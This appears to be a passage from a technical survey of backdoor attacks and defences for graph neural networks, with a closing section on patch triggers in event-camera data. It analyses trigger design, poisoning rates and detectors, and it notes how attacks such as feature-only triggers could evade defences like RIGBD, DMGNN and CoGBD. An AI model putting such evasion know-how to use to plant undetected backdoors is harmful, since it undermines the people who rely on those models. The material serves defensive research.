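Xi and colleagues replaced the mask with a substitution. The defender takes a candidate trigger $g_t$ with nodes $v_1,\dots,v_n$, picks a subgraph $g$ with nodes $u_1,\dots,u_n$ in a clean graph, and swaps one for the other. The cost of the swap is

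$$\Delta(g_t,g)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|X_{v_i}-X_{u_i}\|_1,$$

where $X$ describes both a node's links and its features. For each class $y$, the defender looks for the trigger with the lowest total cost over the clean graphs $D_{\bar y}$ from other classes:

$$\min_{g_t}\sum_{G\in D_{\bar y}}\;\min_{g\subset G}\Delta(g_t,g),$$

on the condition that the model assigns every altered graph to $y$. The inner minimum takes the place of a fixed position, because the defender puts the trigger wherever it changes the graph least.

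The test used 100 graphs from each of the two classes of Toxicant, a molecular dataset, and a GNN pre-trained on ChEMBL, a collection of chemical compounds. Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler attacks that use one universal trigger for all graphs. The first uses a fully connected subgraph and optimises only its features, while the second also optimises its edges. Without a defence, the ASR was 96.4% for GTA, 83.5% for the first universal trigger and 86.0% for the second.

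When a model has only two classes, the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse can't flag either one. Xi and colleagues instead measured how much graphs must change to be classified into each class, and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Their null hypothesis was that the target class requires smaller changes, as it should if the model has a backdoor. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis, so a defender would conclude that the model has no backdoor.

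| Trigger the defender searches for | Unpoisoned model | Universal trigger, fully connected | Universal trigger, optimised edges | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all graphs | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Same edges, features adapted to each graph | $5.8\times10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ |
| Edges and features adapted to each graph | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3\times10^{-4}$ |

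By this test, the GTA model looks like the unpoisoned one. Xi and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse relies on a single shortcut to the target class that works for every input, while GTA gives each graph its own. That does not fully explain the last row, where the defender's triggers also differ between graphs. But adapted triggers needed smaller changes on the unpoisoned model as well, which may leave less room for a backdoor to make the two models differ.

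The result for universal triggers is also weaker than it looks. A large p-value only means that the test could not rule out a backdoor. Xi and colleagues also knew which class to test. The tiny p-values on the unpoisoned model suggest that the other class was easier to reach, so a defender who tested both classes would probably have suspected a backdoor in a clean model.

### STRIP

STRIP blends an incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Xi and colleagues did not test it, arguing that there is no meaningful way to mix two graphs.

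Blending two graphs by averaging their adjacency matrices gives a result that depends on how the nodes are numbered, which is arbitrary. For example, if three nodes form a line and the middle one is numbered 2, the edges are 1–2 and 2–3. If the middle one is numbered 1 instead, the edges are 1–2 and 1–3. Both matrices describe the same graph, but their average is a triangle with one whole edge and two half edges. A GNN trained on whole edges has not been trained to handle half edges.

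A defender could instead treat the two graphs as one disconnected graph. A GNN can classify such a graph, but no messages pass between the two parts, so only the readout mixes them. If the readout averages over nodes, a 12-node graph with a trigger would contribute little next to a clean graph of 100 nodes. The entropy that STRIP measures would then depend on the graphs' sizes as well as the trigger.

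In node classification, the target node and its trigger are already part of a larger graph. The defender could blend the target node's features with another node's and leave the trigger in place. A triggered node would probably keep its prediction, as STRIP requires. But under homophily, a clean node's neighbours tend to share its class, which could also keep its prediction stable and cause false alarms.

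### Clustering, spectral and pruning methods

*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) both argue that image defences are less effective on graphs because they ignore how the nodes are connected. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two more specific reasons. People can often spot a mislabelled image by looking at it, but not a mislabelled node. Triggers in graphs can have any shape, size or position, and may be sparse or dense.

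These reasons count against manual inspection and against searching for one type of subgraph. They apply less to Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which examine activations and can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like. Yang, Tang and colleagues compare their own defence with four others, all graph defences, so their experiments do not test either method.

Message passing gives a more direct reason for doubt. A graph convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of the signals from the target node, its original neighbours and the attached trigger node. If the trigger node has no other links, its weight in this sum is about 0.32 when the target has three original neighbours and 0.07 when the target has 99. The same trigger therefore moves some poisoned nodes much further than others, which spreads them out. In the next layer, part of the trigger's signal also reaches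 clean neighbours and can move them towards the poisoned group.

Both effects make it harder to meet the condition for the guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for Spectral Signatures. The gap between the groups must be large relative to the variation within them. In the Twitter experiment of Zhang and colleagues, about 49 of the 522 training graphs labelled as the target class (9%) would carry the trigger. At that rate, the groups' means would have to be about eight times $\sigma$ apart for the guarantee to hold.

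Zhang, Zhu and colleagues plotted a backdoored GNN's representations in two dimensions and observed that triggered samples form a separate dense area near the target class. Activation Clustering needs this kind of separation, so it might work against some graph attacks. Even on images, how well such defences work depends on the dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested defences with several attacks in the training data at once, and found that Spectral Signatures was the best overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs.

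However, finding the poisoned samples may not be enough. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both end by removing suspicious samples and retraining. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested this step with a detector designed for graphs. Across four attacks on four networks, it found on average 95% of the poisoned target nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes. After ordinary retraining without the detected nodes, the average ASR was still 66%, compared with 85% without a defence. Tran and colleagues had reduced the ASR on images to 2% or less by removing suspicious samples and retraining.

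The nodes the detector missed cannot account for all of this. In 6 of the 16 combinations of attack and network, the detector found every target node and every trigger node. If the ASR had dropped to zero in those six, the average would have been at most 62.5%, even if the attack had always succeeded in the other ten. Some triggers therefore seem to have worked on models trained without any poisoned nodes. They may have acted as adversarial examples, or the models may have assigned some of the nodes to the target class even without a trigger, and cleaning the training data cannot prevent either.

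Fine-Pruning would remove a neuron for every node, because a GNN applies the same weights to all of them. A trigger with unusual features might activate neurons that stay dormant on clean nodes, and pruning could remove those neurons. Fine-Pruning would probably work less well against DPGBA, whose trigger features resemble real ones and may activate the same neurons as clean nodes.

Using a smaller network does not stop GTA. In another test on molecules, Xi and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.4% on a graph convolutional network with one layer and 99.1% on one with three. Overall accuracy was 92.2% with one layer and 95.2% with three. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues transferred a repair method from image models to graphs. They report that their own method, which recovers a trigger and then trains the model to stop responding to it, performed far better than the transferred one on four datasets.

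### Randomized subsampling and its guarantee

Zhang and colleagues adapted a form of randomized smoothing called randomized subsampling, which suits graphs because each pair of nodes is either linked or not. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s=n(n-1)/2$ pairs. In their default setting, the defender does the following:

1. He picks 10% of the pairs at random, keeps any edges between them and deletes all other edges.
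2. He recomputes node features that depend on the edges, such as the number of edges, and classifies the resulting graph.
3. He repeats this 100 times and returns the most common label.

The trigger can affect a vote only if the subsample includes at least one pair that the trigger changed. If it changed 8 pairs and the defender keeps each with probability 0.1, a subsample misses all of them with probability $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. When the defender picks exactly $z$ pairs and the trigger changed $R$, the probability of missing them all is

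$$q(R)=\binom{s-R}{z}\bigg/\binom{s}{z}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns a subsample of the clean graph to the winning label. Subsamples that miss the trigger are the same for the clean and the triggered graph, so the trigger can take away at most $1-q(R)$ of this probability. The label keeps its majority if $p-(1-q(R))>1/2$, or

$$q(R)>1.5-p.$$

Whenever this certificate holds, adding the trigger cannot change the predicted label, whatever the trigger's shape and even if the model has a backdoor.

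The defender has to estimate $p$ from the votes. Zhang and colleagues use a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100 votes agree, this bound is only 0.933, so $q(R)$ must exceed 0.567. That allows at most 5 changed pairs, since $0.9^5\approx0.59$ and $0.9^6\approx0.53$. A three-node trigger changes at most 3 pairs, but a four-node trigger can change 6, so the guarantee only covers triggers of up to three nodes. If the defender kept only 1% of the pairs, the guarantee could cover triggers of up to about ten nodes in a graph of average size for the Twitter dataset, but the model would then have to classify the account from 20 of the graph's 1,953 pairs.

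The guarantee covers only changes to edges and to features computed from them, so it does not apply to a trigger whose features the attacker sets directly. It also does not show that the label is correct.

In practice, subsampling sometimes worked far beyond the certified size. These are the results on Twitter with a 13-node trigger:

| Model trained on poisoned data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
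| No defence | 69% | 82% |
| Subsampling only at test time | 43% | 97% |
| Subsampling during training and at test time | 69% | 35% |

Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report a smaller benefit for the same trigger size, with the ASR falling by 39 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2. Either result brings the ASR much closer to 24%, the share of triggered graphs that an unpoisoned model assigned to the target class.

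The certificate does not explain this success. A 13-node trigger covers 78 node pairs, and at the average density of the Twitter graphs it would change about 38 of them. Only about 2% of subsamples would miss every change. Most subsamples contain a small part of the trigger, which was apparently often too little to activate the backdoor. With a 19-node trigger, 30% of the average graph size, subsampling lowered the ASR by less than one percentage point.

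Keeping more pairs improved clean accuracy but also raised the ASR. Using more than ten votes made little difference. The training step was essential, because a model trained on complete graphs performs poorly when nine tenths of the pairs are missing. Someone who receives a finished model therefore can't add subsampling without retraining it.

*Graph Backdoor* tests randomized smoothing by randomly removing parts of the graph and setting some of the remaining node features to zero. Stronger randomisation reduced GTA's ASR but also lowered clean accuracy, so Xi and colleagues concluded that the defence may not be viable. However, they applied it only when classifying graphs, without the training step that made such a large difference on Twitter. Their result is therefore evidence against adding smoothing to a model trained without it, but does not show how GTA would fare against a model trained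 with subsampling.

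## Defences that use graph structure

Defences built for graphs search for traces that a trigger leaves around the node it is attached to. The trigger's nodes may have unusual features, they may determine that node's prediction almost on their own, and removing the edge to them may change the prediction. Most of these defences protect node classification, and their tests usually cover GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, the three main attacks with trained generators.

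### Dissimilar neighbours and outliers

The simplest defence is edge pruning, which Dai and colleagues proposed in the same paper as UGBA. The defender deletes the edges that join the least similar nodes. In a stricter version, the defender also discards the labels of those nodes. Pruning works against GTA but not against UGBA, whose generator keeps each trigger similar to its target.

Graph outlier detection, which appeared together with DPGBA, examines nodes instead of edges. The defender trains a graph auto-encoder, a network that compresses the graph's data and then reconstructs it, and removes the nodes that the network reconstructs poorly. This catches UGBA's triggers, which can be outliers even when they resemble their target nodes. It does not catch DPGBA's triggers, because that attack's generator learns to imitate real nodes.

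*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested both defences on six networks. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the six networks.

| Attack | No defence | Edge pruning | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75–100% | 0–28% | 0–2% |
| UGBA | 93–100% | 91–99% | 0–2% |
| DPGBA | 91–100% | 89–95% | 90–99% |

Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points and outlier detection by at most 1.2.

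Other groups found that DPGBA does not always survive pruning. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, measured an ASR of 0.2% on OGB-arxiv and 21% on Cora after pruning. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, measured 21% on OGB-arxiv but 94% on Cora. A trigger node can look like a real node somewhere in the network and still be unlike the node it is attached to. Pan and colleagues compared nodes with the combined features of their neighbours on OGB-arxiv and found an average similarity of 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.80 for UGBA's trigger nodes and 0.09 for DPGBA's, a gap large enough that pruning should work against DPGBA.

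Outlier detection also did worse in tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues, where GTA still had an ASR of 98% on Cora and 95% on Pubmed. On OGB-arxiv the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. The team applied pruning and outlier detection only to the training graph, although a defender can also apply them to new data. This may explain why some triggers still worked.

### Cutting out the subgraph behind a prediction

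In a triggered graph, the trigger should be the part that most influences the prediction, so an explanation method such as GNNExplainer should identify it. According to Sui and colleagues, earlier detectors used explanations to separate triggered samples from clean ones but did not remove the backdoor. Their method, DMGNN, cuts the suspected trigger out of the data.

DMGNN uses counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to the input that change the model's prediction. If deleting a few edges moves a node out of the target class, those edges may belong to a trigger. This can work even when the trigger's features are ordinary, because the search depends on the effect of the edges.

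The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. He adds random noise to the adjacency matrix, which creates a series of increasingly altered graphs.
2. He trains a second network to turn these noisy graphs into graphs that resemble the original but receive a different prediction.
3. To find the target class, he checks whether the subgraphs he found for a class also push samples from other classes into it. Those found for the target class should do so consistently.
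4. He obtains several candidate subgraphs for each poisoned node. He refines them until the model's confidence in the target class reaches 0.9, then deletes the one whose removal gives the highest confidence in some other class.

The loss for the second step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_d,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is small if the model gives up its original prediction and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is small if the new graph stays close to the original. Sui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Much larger values favour graphs that change the prediction but look unrealistic.

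With 3% of the training data poisoned, DMGNN reduced the attack success rate of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv from 86–96% to between 0.5% and 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points, from 85.3% to 81.9% for DPGBA on Pubmed. On Cora, the attack success rate stayed below 3% as the share of poisoned data varied from 1% to 9%.

Both parts of the method matter. When Sui and colleagues trained without $\mathcal{L}_c$, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 72%. When they skipped the refinement in the fourth step, the ASR stayed low, but clean accuracy on Pubmed fell by more than 20%, presumably because the defender also deleted useful edges.

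All three attacks predate DMGNN, so none was designed to evade it. An attacker could evade it with a trigger made only of altered node features. DMGNN's search changes edges but leaves node features unchanged, so it would find no trigger subgraph to delete.

### Dropping edges at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed RIGBD, a defence that also tests the effect of removing edges but does not need an explanation for each node. They first trained a backdoored model on OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers and removed each node's edges one at a time. Removing the edge to a trigger changed the node's prediction much more than removing an ordinary edge.

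Checking edges one by one is slow, because the computation time grows quickly with the number of neighbours. It also fails if two edges attach the trigger to its target, since the trigger still works through one edge when the other is removed. RIGBD therefore drops many edges at once. In each of $K$ runs, the defender drops each edge with probability $\beta$ and classifies all nodes again. On OGB-arxiv, ten such runs took 0.09 seconds, compared with 42.56 seconds for testing edges individually.

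If $p_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$ on the full graph and $p_i^k$ its prediction in run $k$, the node's score is

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^k\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. A high score means the prediction changes a lot when edges are removed.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, $K=20$ and one edge attaches the trigger. The expected number of runs without the trigger is $20\times0.5=10$, and the chance that the edge remains in all 20 runs is about one in a million. If two edges attach the trigger, both disappear in a quarter of the runs on average, or 5 of the 20.

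These counts are too high for nodes with few neighbours, because RIGBD restores a node's edges whenever a run would delete all of them. If the target has only one other neighbour, the trigger is missing in about 5 runs instead of 10. If the trigger is the target's only neighbour, it is never missing.

The score is useful only if predictions for clean nodes stay stable. RIGBD therefore computes each node's representation from its neighbours alone during this test. If it included the node's own features, dropping neighbours would give those features more weight and could change a clean node's prediction.

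Zhang, Lin and colleagues support this choice with a theoretical analysis. They assume that a node's features depend on its class, are independent of each other and have an upper limit. Under these assumptions, random dropping does not change one layer's expected output for a clean node, before the layer applies its nonlinear function. Large deviations from this expected output become exponentially less likely as more neighbours remain.

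The theory therefore explains why clean nodes should have low scores, especially if they have many neighbours. Whether poisoned nodes have high scores depends on how sensitive the trained classifier is to the trigger, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments, not from the theory.

The defender then ranks the labelled nodes by their scores and takes the label of the top node as the target class. He goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as the suspects $V_s$. Finally, he trains a new model $f$ by minimising

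$$\sum_{v\in V_s}\log f(v)_{y_t}+\sum_{v\in V_L\setminus V_s}\mathcal{L}\big(f(v),y_v\big).$$

The first sum lowers the model's confidence in the target class $y_t$ for suspect nodes, whose triggers are still attached, so the model learns not to associate the trigger with that class. The second sum is ordinary training on the other labelled nodes.

This training can work even if the defender misses most of the poisoned nodes. With $\beta=0.1$ and $K=2$, RIGBD found only 17% of them on OGB-arxiv, yet DPGBA's ASR fell to 1.9%. Deleting the same 17% and training normally left an ASR of about 80%. Deleting every trigger would not fully work either, because a model trained on Cora without any triggers still assigned 35% of nodes with DPGBA triggers to the target class, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven classes.

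In the main tests, with 20 runs and a drop rate of 0.5, RIGBD reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 75–100% to at most 0.34% on all six networks. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Randomized smoothing, which also classifies altered copies of the graph but takes a majority vote, left ASRs of 21–58%. When a trigger survives in about half the copies, the vote is almost equally likely to go either way, but the disagreement between copies is a clear sign of an attack.

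Sui and colleagues object that RIGBD teaches the model which class to avoid for a suspected node, but not which class is correct. If many poisoned nodes come from the same class, accuracy on that class may fall. In their own tests, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

Triggers in node features are a more serious problem because they don't depend on edges. SPEAR, a recent attack of this kind, leaves all of the graph's edges unchanged. In the version that Pan and colleagues tested, it changes 2% of a node's features, with a minimum of five. When they dropped edges around poisoned nodes, the predictions for those nodes changed no more than for clean nodes. Against the RIGBD defence, SPEAR had an ASR of 62% on Cora, 90% on Pubmed, 97% on OGB-arxiv and almost 100% on Flickr.

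### A mixture of experts

Feng and colleagues' method, RGMoE, compares many models on the same graph, whereas RIGBD compares one model's predictions on many altered graphs. RGMoE is a mixture of experts, a network that contains several smaller networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each input. Both the experts and the router are GNNs.

RGMoE tries to increase the number of experts that resist the attack and to make the router choose them. The idea came from a test with 48 experts on OGB-arxiv. UGBA's attack success rate was below 20% on about a fifth of the experts, apparently because they relied on information that the trigger did not affect. But the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these experts.

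To make the experts more diverse, Feng and colleagues estimate how much each neighbour contributes to an expert's representation of a node. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A term in the loss then penalises pairs of experts whose estimated contributions are too similar. An expert that relies on different neighbours may then ignore an attached trigger node.

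RGMoE trains its router in a second stage. It treats a node as suspicious if the experts' disagreement about that node is more than one standard deviation above the average. On suspicious nodes, the router learns to match the average prediction of all experts instead of the given label. Since resistant experts tend to disagree with the others on poisoned nodes, this makes the router more likely to use the resistant experts.

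GTA, UGBA and DPGBA had ASRs of 90–100% against an ordinary graph convolutional network on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. RGMoE lowered every ASR to 3.2% or less, with the highest for GTA on OGB-arxiv. Its clean accuracy was often higher than the ordinary network's and never more than 0.2 percentage points lower. RGMoE also helped against attacks that only try to reduce accuracy. When an attacker changed 10% of the edges in OGB-arxiv, RGMoE's accuracy was 39.9% and the ordinary network's was 34.5%.

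The method needs a large number of experts. With only 12, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 25% on three of the four networks and varied widely between runs, while with 48 it was close to zero. When Feng and colleagues removed the term that makes the experts diverse, UGBA's ASR was about 20% on Pubmed and 40% on OGB-arxiv.

The three backdoor attacks in these tests all attach nodes. RGMoE would probably be less effective against a feature trigger such as SPEAR, which is in the target node's own features, because experts that rely on different neighbours can still use those features.

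### Feature homophily

Pan and colleagues designed CoGBD to detect feature triggers as well as attached subgraphs. They compare each node with its surroundings using what they call feature-based homophily,

$$H(v)=\mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\;\mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u:u\in N(v)\}\big),$$

where AGGR combines the features of $v$'s neighbours and $\mathrm{sim}$ can be cosine similarity. A foreign node attached to $v$ changes the second argument, and a trigger in $v$'s own features changes the first, so both can lower $H(v)$. Edge pruning compares only the two ends of each edge, whereas this measure compares a node with its whole neighbourhood.

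One paper states a theorem that, under any effective attack, poisoned nodes have lower feature-based homophily on average than clean nodes. Its measurements agree, but the size of the gap varies. For SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, average homophily was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for poisoned ones. On Flickr the averages were 0.320 and 0.310, a difference too small to identify individual poisoned nodes reliably.

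CoGBD therefore doesn't use this measure alone. The defender trains an auto-encoder to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and the sum of its neighbours' features $m_i$. If the reconstructions are $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{m}_i$, the node's error is

$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2+\alpha\,\|m_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2+\beta\,\|x_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. The last term is large if the node's features don't match what the model predicts for its neighbourhood, so of the three it is the closest to feature-based homophily. Most nodes are clean, so the auto-encoder mainly learns their patterns and should reconstruct poisoned nodes less well.

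The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes, and trains the model not to predict the labels of suspected target nodes, much as in RIGBD. Because many flagged nodes are clean, CoGBD also weights each node by its error. According to the text, a larger error is meant to make a node more suspicious, but the printed formula has a minus sign that reverses this, so anyone implementing the method would have to check it.

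The weights matter because 3% is a generous limit. The OGB-arxiv training set has about 135,000 nodes, so the defender flags about 4,000, but SPEAR poisoned only 565. At most one in seven flagged nodes was therefore poisoned. Without the weights, clean accuracy under SPEAR fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with CoGBD | Largest loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points |
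|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 93–100% | 0–0.9% | 0.1 |
| UGBA | 99–100% | 0–2.9% | 0.8 |
| DPGBA | 97–100% | 0–0.1% | 1.0 |
| SPEAR | 93–100% | 0–7.3% | 0.7 |

These results cover Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. When Pan and colleagues removed the third term of the error, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv rose to 79%, while SPEAR's stayed at zero. The defence therefore needed this term, the one closest to homophily, against DPGBA but not against SPEAR, the attack that motivated the method.

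These four attacks were not built to evade CoGBD. An attacker who knew about it could choose feature changes that keep a node similar to its neighbours, as UGBA does with the nodes it attaches. This would restrict which features the attacker could change and might weaken the trigger.

### Influence inside and outside the trigger

Yang, Tang and colleagues based their defence, PRAETORIAN, on the observation that an attached trigger works only if it sends its target enough signal to override the other neighbours. The attacker therefore needs either many trigger nodes that act together or a few very influential ones, and PRAETORIAN gives each node a score for each possibility.

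The internal-correlation score measures how easily a model can predict a node's features from the features of the nodes around it. The defender trains an auto-encoder that hides some nodes' features and reconstructs them from the rest of the graph. The defender then hides one node at a time and scores it as 1 divided by the reconstruction error. Trigger nodes should be easy to reconstruct because the same distinctive pattern occurs in many places.

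CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, whereas PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct. Either can be a sign of a trigger. A trigger may be unlike its surroundings but occur often enough for a model to memorise it, and PRAETORIAN's auto-encoder can also use the other nodes of the same trigger to reconstruct a node. Whether a model memorises the trigger or reconstructs it poorly then depends on how the defender trains the model.

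For the external-influence score, the defender hides node $i$'s features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(y_j\,\|\,\bar{y}_j\big)+\mathrm{JS}\big(y_j\,\|\,\bar{y}_j\big)\Big).$$

Here $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the predictions before and after hiding the features, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of the KL divergence.

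The defender combines the two scores and passes them along the edges, so that a suspicious trigger node also raises the score of its target. The defender then ranks the labelled nodes by score and places the cut-off at the largest gap between consecutive scores. If there is no clear gap, PRAETORIAN flags nothing. It also ignores groups of fewer than five suspicious nodes with the same label. In the final training step, the defender removes the detected nodes from the ordinary training data and trains the model not to assign the target class to the poisoned targets or the trigger nodes.

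Yang, Tang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against four attacks, the three above and one that uses a fixed subgraph, on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It lowered the average ASR from 85.0% to 0.55%, and the highest remaining ASR was 3.7%, for UGBA on Pubmed. Average clean accuracy was 68.8% with PRAETORIAN, compared with 67.9% for the undefended models and 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs.

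Neither score was sufficient alone. On OGB-arxiv, the attack success rate was 96% for GTA when the defender used only internal correlation, and 93% for DPGBA when the defender used only external influence.

They also tested attackers who adapt to the defence:

- In the most successful attack that did not cause a large loss of accuracy, each trigger is a single node, which leaves no internal pattern. The attacker attaches it to nodes that already belong to the target class, so hiding it hardly changes their predictions. With ten poisoned nodes, a version based on DPGBA had an ASR of 54% without the defence and 18% with it. With 40 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found more of the triggers and the ASR fell below 1%.
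- Adding random noise to a fixed subgraph weakens its internal pattern, and poisoning more nodes reduces the attack's dependence on any single trigger node. This attack could exceed an ASR of 80%, but it needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers. Clean accuracy then fell by at least 10 percentage points, which a victim would probably notice.
- Attackers who optimised the trigger with full knowledge of the defence had an ASR close to zero. Using weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time also failed. When the attacker used several target classes, the ASR was at most 2.2%.

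These tests support PRAETORIAN more strongly than a comparison with existing attacks alone would, but in all of them the attacker attaches nodes. A feature-only trigger mainly changes the prediction for the poisoned node itself, while the external-influence score would measure that node's effect on its neighbours.

### Conflicting results for RIGBD

RIGBD appears in all the later comparisons, and its results differ widely. The table shows the ASR that remained under RIGBD on Cora and OGB-arxiv, rounded to whole percentages.

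| Attack and network | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Sui and colleagues | Liu and Li | Yang, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0% | 10% | 2% | 6% | 20% | 58% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7% | 17% | 95% |
| UGBA, Cora | 0% | 13% | 6% | 7% | 21% | 93% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 42% | 0% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 22% | 75% |
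| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 60% | 61% |

The values from Liu and Li are averages over supervised, contrastive and prompt-based models, on which the older attacks were already weaker. This column therefore measures something different from the others.

The number of poisoned nodes explains only part of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues poisoned the same number of nodes as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (40 on Cora and 565 on OGB-arxiv) and got similar results. Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned only 10 nodes on Cora, which leaves RIGBD fewer poisoned nodes to find. But they also poisoned 565 on OGB-arxiv, where GTA still had an ASR of 95%. They tuned the attacks for high success before applying any defence, which may have produced stronger triggers.

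RIGBD chooses the target class from the label of the highest-scoring node alone. If that node is clean and belongs to another class, the defender trains the model against the wrong class and leaves the backdoor in place. This could also explain why RIGBD stopped some attacks completely and hardly affected others in the tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues.

The disagreement is sharpest for Liu and Li's own attack, CP-GBA, which kept an average ASR of about 90% under RIGBD. The ASR was still 78–84% in their experiments with supervised models, so the unfamiliar training methods do not explain this result.

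How CP-GBA evades RIGBD is less clear, since its triggers still reach their targets through edges that the defender can drop. The triggers may not depend entirely on a backdoor. They start as real subgraphs around nodes of the target class, and under homophily, attaching such a subgraph could move a node's prediction towards that class even in an unpoisoned model. Testing CP-GBA's triggers on a model trained on clean data would show how much of the attack's success comes from this effect.

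## Patch and noise triggers in event-camera data

The first backdoor attack on event-camera (or "neuromorphic") data copied the square patch of *BadNets*. *Backdoor Attacks on Spiking NNs and Neuromorphic Datasets*, a conference poster by Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2022), added a square to recordings of digits and hand gestures, either in the same place in every time bin or in a different place in each. With 10% of the gesture recordings poisoned and a square 10% the size of the frame, both versions had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. With 1% poisoned, a square of that size had an ASR of only 1%, while one three times as large, with a different polarity, had an ASR of 99%.

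In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad and colleagues tested these two triggers in many more settings and added two new ones. The attacker is hired to train the model and gives altered recordings the target label. All recordings have 16 time bins.

### Static and moving patches

The attacker overwrites a square of pixels with one of the four possible values (no event, a rise, a fall, or both). The static trigger repeats this square in every bin. This looks unnatural because an event camera mostly records movement, so a defender could search for a part of the recording that never moves.

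The moving trigger shifts the square two pixels to the right in each bin. If the square has side $s$, starts with its corner at row $a$ and column $b$, and the frame is $w$ pixels wide, then in bin $t$ (counting from 0) it covers the rows from $a$ to $a+s$ and the columns from

$$(b+2t)\bmod w\quad\text{to}\quad(b+s+2t)\bmod w.$$

Because of the remainder operation, a square that leaves the frame on the right comes back on the left. Over 16 bins the square travels 30 pixels, almost the full width of an N-MNIST recording but less than a quarter of the width of a gesture recording. Abad and colleagues tried a shift of one pixel, but the square then sometimes seemed to stand still.

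A static patch of 1% of the frame size worked only on N-MNIST. CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128-Gesture needed a patch of about 10%, as did N-Caltech101 in most positions. The number of poisoned recordings also mattered, especially for DVS128-Gesture, which is small. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 12 of its 1,176 training recordings contain the trigger (the paper gives the number as one, which would fit a rate of 0.1%). That was too few for a small patch to work, but a patch of 30% of the frame size still had an attack success rate of 99%.

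Whether a patch's polarity works as a trigger depends on the pixels it covers. A patch of "no event" pixels in an empty corner changes nothing, so the model has no trigger to learn. On N-MNIST, such a patch worked in the middle of the image, where it blacked out part of the digit. It also worked in the bottom right corner of CIFAR10-DVS recordings, which contain so much noise that an empty square stands out.

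A static patch in the middle can hide the object the model is supposed to recognise. A moving patch uncovers the object again, which lets the model learn both the object and the trigger. On the gesture data, moving patches that started in the middle had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with two of the four polarities. But a moving patch is also more complicated, and Abad and colleagues suggest that the model needs more data to learn it. Moving "no event" patches in the bottom right corner failed on the harder datasets, including CIFAR10-DVS, where the static version had succeeded.

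### Choosing the region and polarity

The "smart" trigger replaces the attacker's guess about position and polarity with a count. The attacker divides the frame into a grid, which in the experiments had nine regions, and measures how much happens in each. For a region $v$, the activity is

$$A(v)=\sum_{x}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in v}\;\sum_{t}c_{ij}(x,t),$$

where the first sum runs over the recordings to be poisoned. The term $c_{ij}(x,t)$ is 1 if pixel $(i,j)$ changes to a different value in bin $t$ and the new value is not "no event", and 0 otherwise. A pixel that goes from no event to a rise, then to a fall, then back to no event therefore counts twice.

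The attacker picks the region with the highest activity and the polarity that occurs least often there. The patch moves smoothly but randomly within that region. The region and polarity are chosen once for the whole dataset, so they are the same in every poisoned recording.

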